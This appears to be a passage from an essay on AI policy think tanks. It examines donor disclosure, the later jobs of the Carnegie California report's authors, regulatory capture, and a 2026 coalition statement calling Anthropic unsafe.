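American private foundations must disclose their grants, but most charities do not have to tell the public who funds them. An outsider can therefore trace money from a foundation worried about AI to RAND more easily than money from a technology company to an institute that opposes regulation. What the public knows about the donors to Cato, R Street and most other institutes depends heavily on what the institutes or their donors choose to reveal. The funding of safety institutes is better documented, but other institutes may also have donors with strong opinions.

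Institutes on the right also receive money from people concerned about AI risk. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records that Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave RAND $1 million in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also lists the fund's general support for the Foundation for American Innovation, whose researcher Daniel King praised the FRONTIER Act. The money may have encouraged that praise, or the fund may have looked for conservatives who already took the risks seriously.

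Andreessen's interest is more direct, because his firm invests in AI companies and rules that slow those companies could cost the firm money. But he may also have invested in technology because he believes what his manifesto says.

### Where the Carnegie report's authors went

The author notes in the November 2026 report on California's AI law by Ziosi and colleagues give unusual detail about careers. Six of the report's eighteen contributors (thirteen writers and five advisers) have since changed jobs.

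| Person | Role | Now at |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Writer | Anthropic |
| Stephen Clare | Writer | Coefficient Giving |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Writer | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | Writer | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Marta Ziosi | Writer | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Dean Ball | Adviser | OpenAI |

Cuéllar's move raises the most obvious suspicion, because the report advises California on applying a law to companies like his new employer. Ball's is similar, and he came from the Foundation for American Innovation, so companies recruit from the right as well. Chen joined the office that receives incident reports under the law. That could give him an interest in enlarging its role, but the office also gains someone who understands frontier AI. The staff who moved to Coefficient Giving bring knowledge of the field that is useful to a grantmaker,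 but they may then help decide which of their former colleagues get money.

Carvão and colleagues point out that an industry can capture its regulator without corruption, through its greater expertise, its influence over the agenda and the movement of staff between the two. The same could happen to a think tank. A researcher who hopes to work for one of the few leading AI companies may leave out a harsh recommendation without being asked. The Carnegie report offers mixed evidence of such influence. It would let companies design their own safety practices, which they presumably like, but it also calls for stronger outside assessment and fuller reporting of incidents, which would burden them.

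The notes give each person's new employer but not when they began discussing the job. If Cuéllar first spoke to Anthropic after finishing his part, the job offer could hardly have affected it, though the hope of one might have. Institutes could ask authors to declare such discussions and to stop work on any recommendation that affects the prospective employer. But they should not assume that industry experience always makes people loyal, since Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and became one of its best-known critics.

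### Influence or shared belief?

Critics usually charge that donors buy conclusions. RAND says its donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and it publishes its financial statements and a list of funders. It also says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, but no institute can promise that about itself. Carnegie discloses its authors' job moves and had the California report reviewed. Outside review can catch a bad argument, but it will help less if the reviewers share the authors' assumptions.

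These safeguards mainly prevent a donor from interfering with a particular study, but do little about a donor who chooses researchers for the conclusions they are likely to reach. The table uses invented numbers for the share of researchers who support licensing for frontier AI. It compares choosing researchers this way with a case where money changes people's minds.

| | Before the grants | After the grants |
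|---|---|---|
| **Donor chooses people who agree** | | |
| Researchers with a grant | 80% | 80% |
| Researchers without one | 40% | 40% |
| **Grants change minds** | | |
| Researchers with a grant | 40% | 80% |
| Researchers without one | 40% | 40% |

A survey taken after the grants would show the same gap in both cases, so an investigator would need to know what the researchers thought beforehand. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would be better still, since the two groups should be similar in other ways. Grantmakers have the records for such a study and could let outsiders carry it out. An investigator could also check whether an institute's advice changed after it lost a major donor, and compare what the same person recommended before and after job talks began.

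Even if donors only support people who already agree with them, their money affects what legislators read. Suppose five researchers favour licensing and five oppose it, and each publishes two papers a year. A donor gives the five supporters enough money to publish six papers each. Legislators now receive 30 papers for licensing and 10 against, although nobody has changed their mind. A legislator who counted papers would think that three-quarters of experts favoured licensing. Researchers who held their views before they were funded therefore have a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, but not to the complaint that rich donors have too much say in the debate.

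### A test case: the statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, several leaders of institutes concerned with AI safety publicly attacked the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The attack contrasts with the claim, sometimes made by critics, that such institutes serve the leading companies by making their products sound powerful and by supporting rules that only large firms can afford.

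The prominent signatories include the heads of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), MIRI and FLI, and of the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) stresses that the signatories rarely agree about AI, since they include open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists as well as safety researchers. CAIS's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says CAIS "joined" the coalition, but its newsletter says CAIS led the statement.

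These institutes seem unlikely to take instructions from Anthropic, since they attacked the company when investors were paying the most attention. The attacks apparently had little effect on the share sale. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The statement is weaker evidence about the leading companies as a group. Anthropic's rivals might gain if staff or investors lost confidence in it, and one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. This does not show that any rival was behind the statement. The signatories say that the rivals are racing too, and that they singled out Anthropic because of its safety branding. The statement also leaves open whether the rules these institutes support would favour large firms. Nobody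 from RAND, Carnegie or the AI Futures Project is on the published list of prominent signatories, so the statement provides little evidence about them.

Some of CAIS's charges against Anthropic deserve more weight than others. Constantin reports its complaint that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. That was a real retreat from an earlier promise, but Hendrycks himself argued in 2023 that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, which partly defends Anthropic. The strength of the charge about regulation depends on the details of the bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found a leaked draft of the company's own bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

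The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already graded the companies in July. Anthropic came first of nine, but with only a C+, or 2.66 points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. No company got an A in any category. FLI's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also named Anthropic among the companies that had gradually reversed their bans on military uses. Four months later, FLI's chair and its president both signed the statement, which makes it harder to read Anthropic's first place as favouritism. The two judgements are compatible, because a company can be, as Mowshowitz puts it, "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

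Safety institutes have publicly called Anthropic unsafe, so they have little reason to treat it leniently, but they may find it harder to judge a bill it supports. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training, much of which the institutes have requested. If Congress takes up the plan, they will have to decide whether to distrust the rules because Anthropic supports them or use that support to help pass them.
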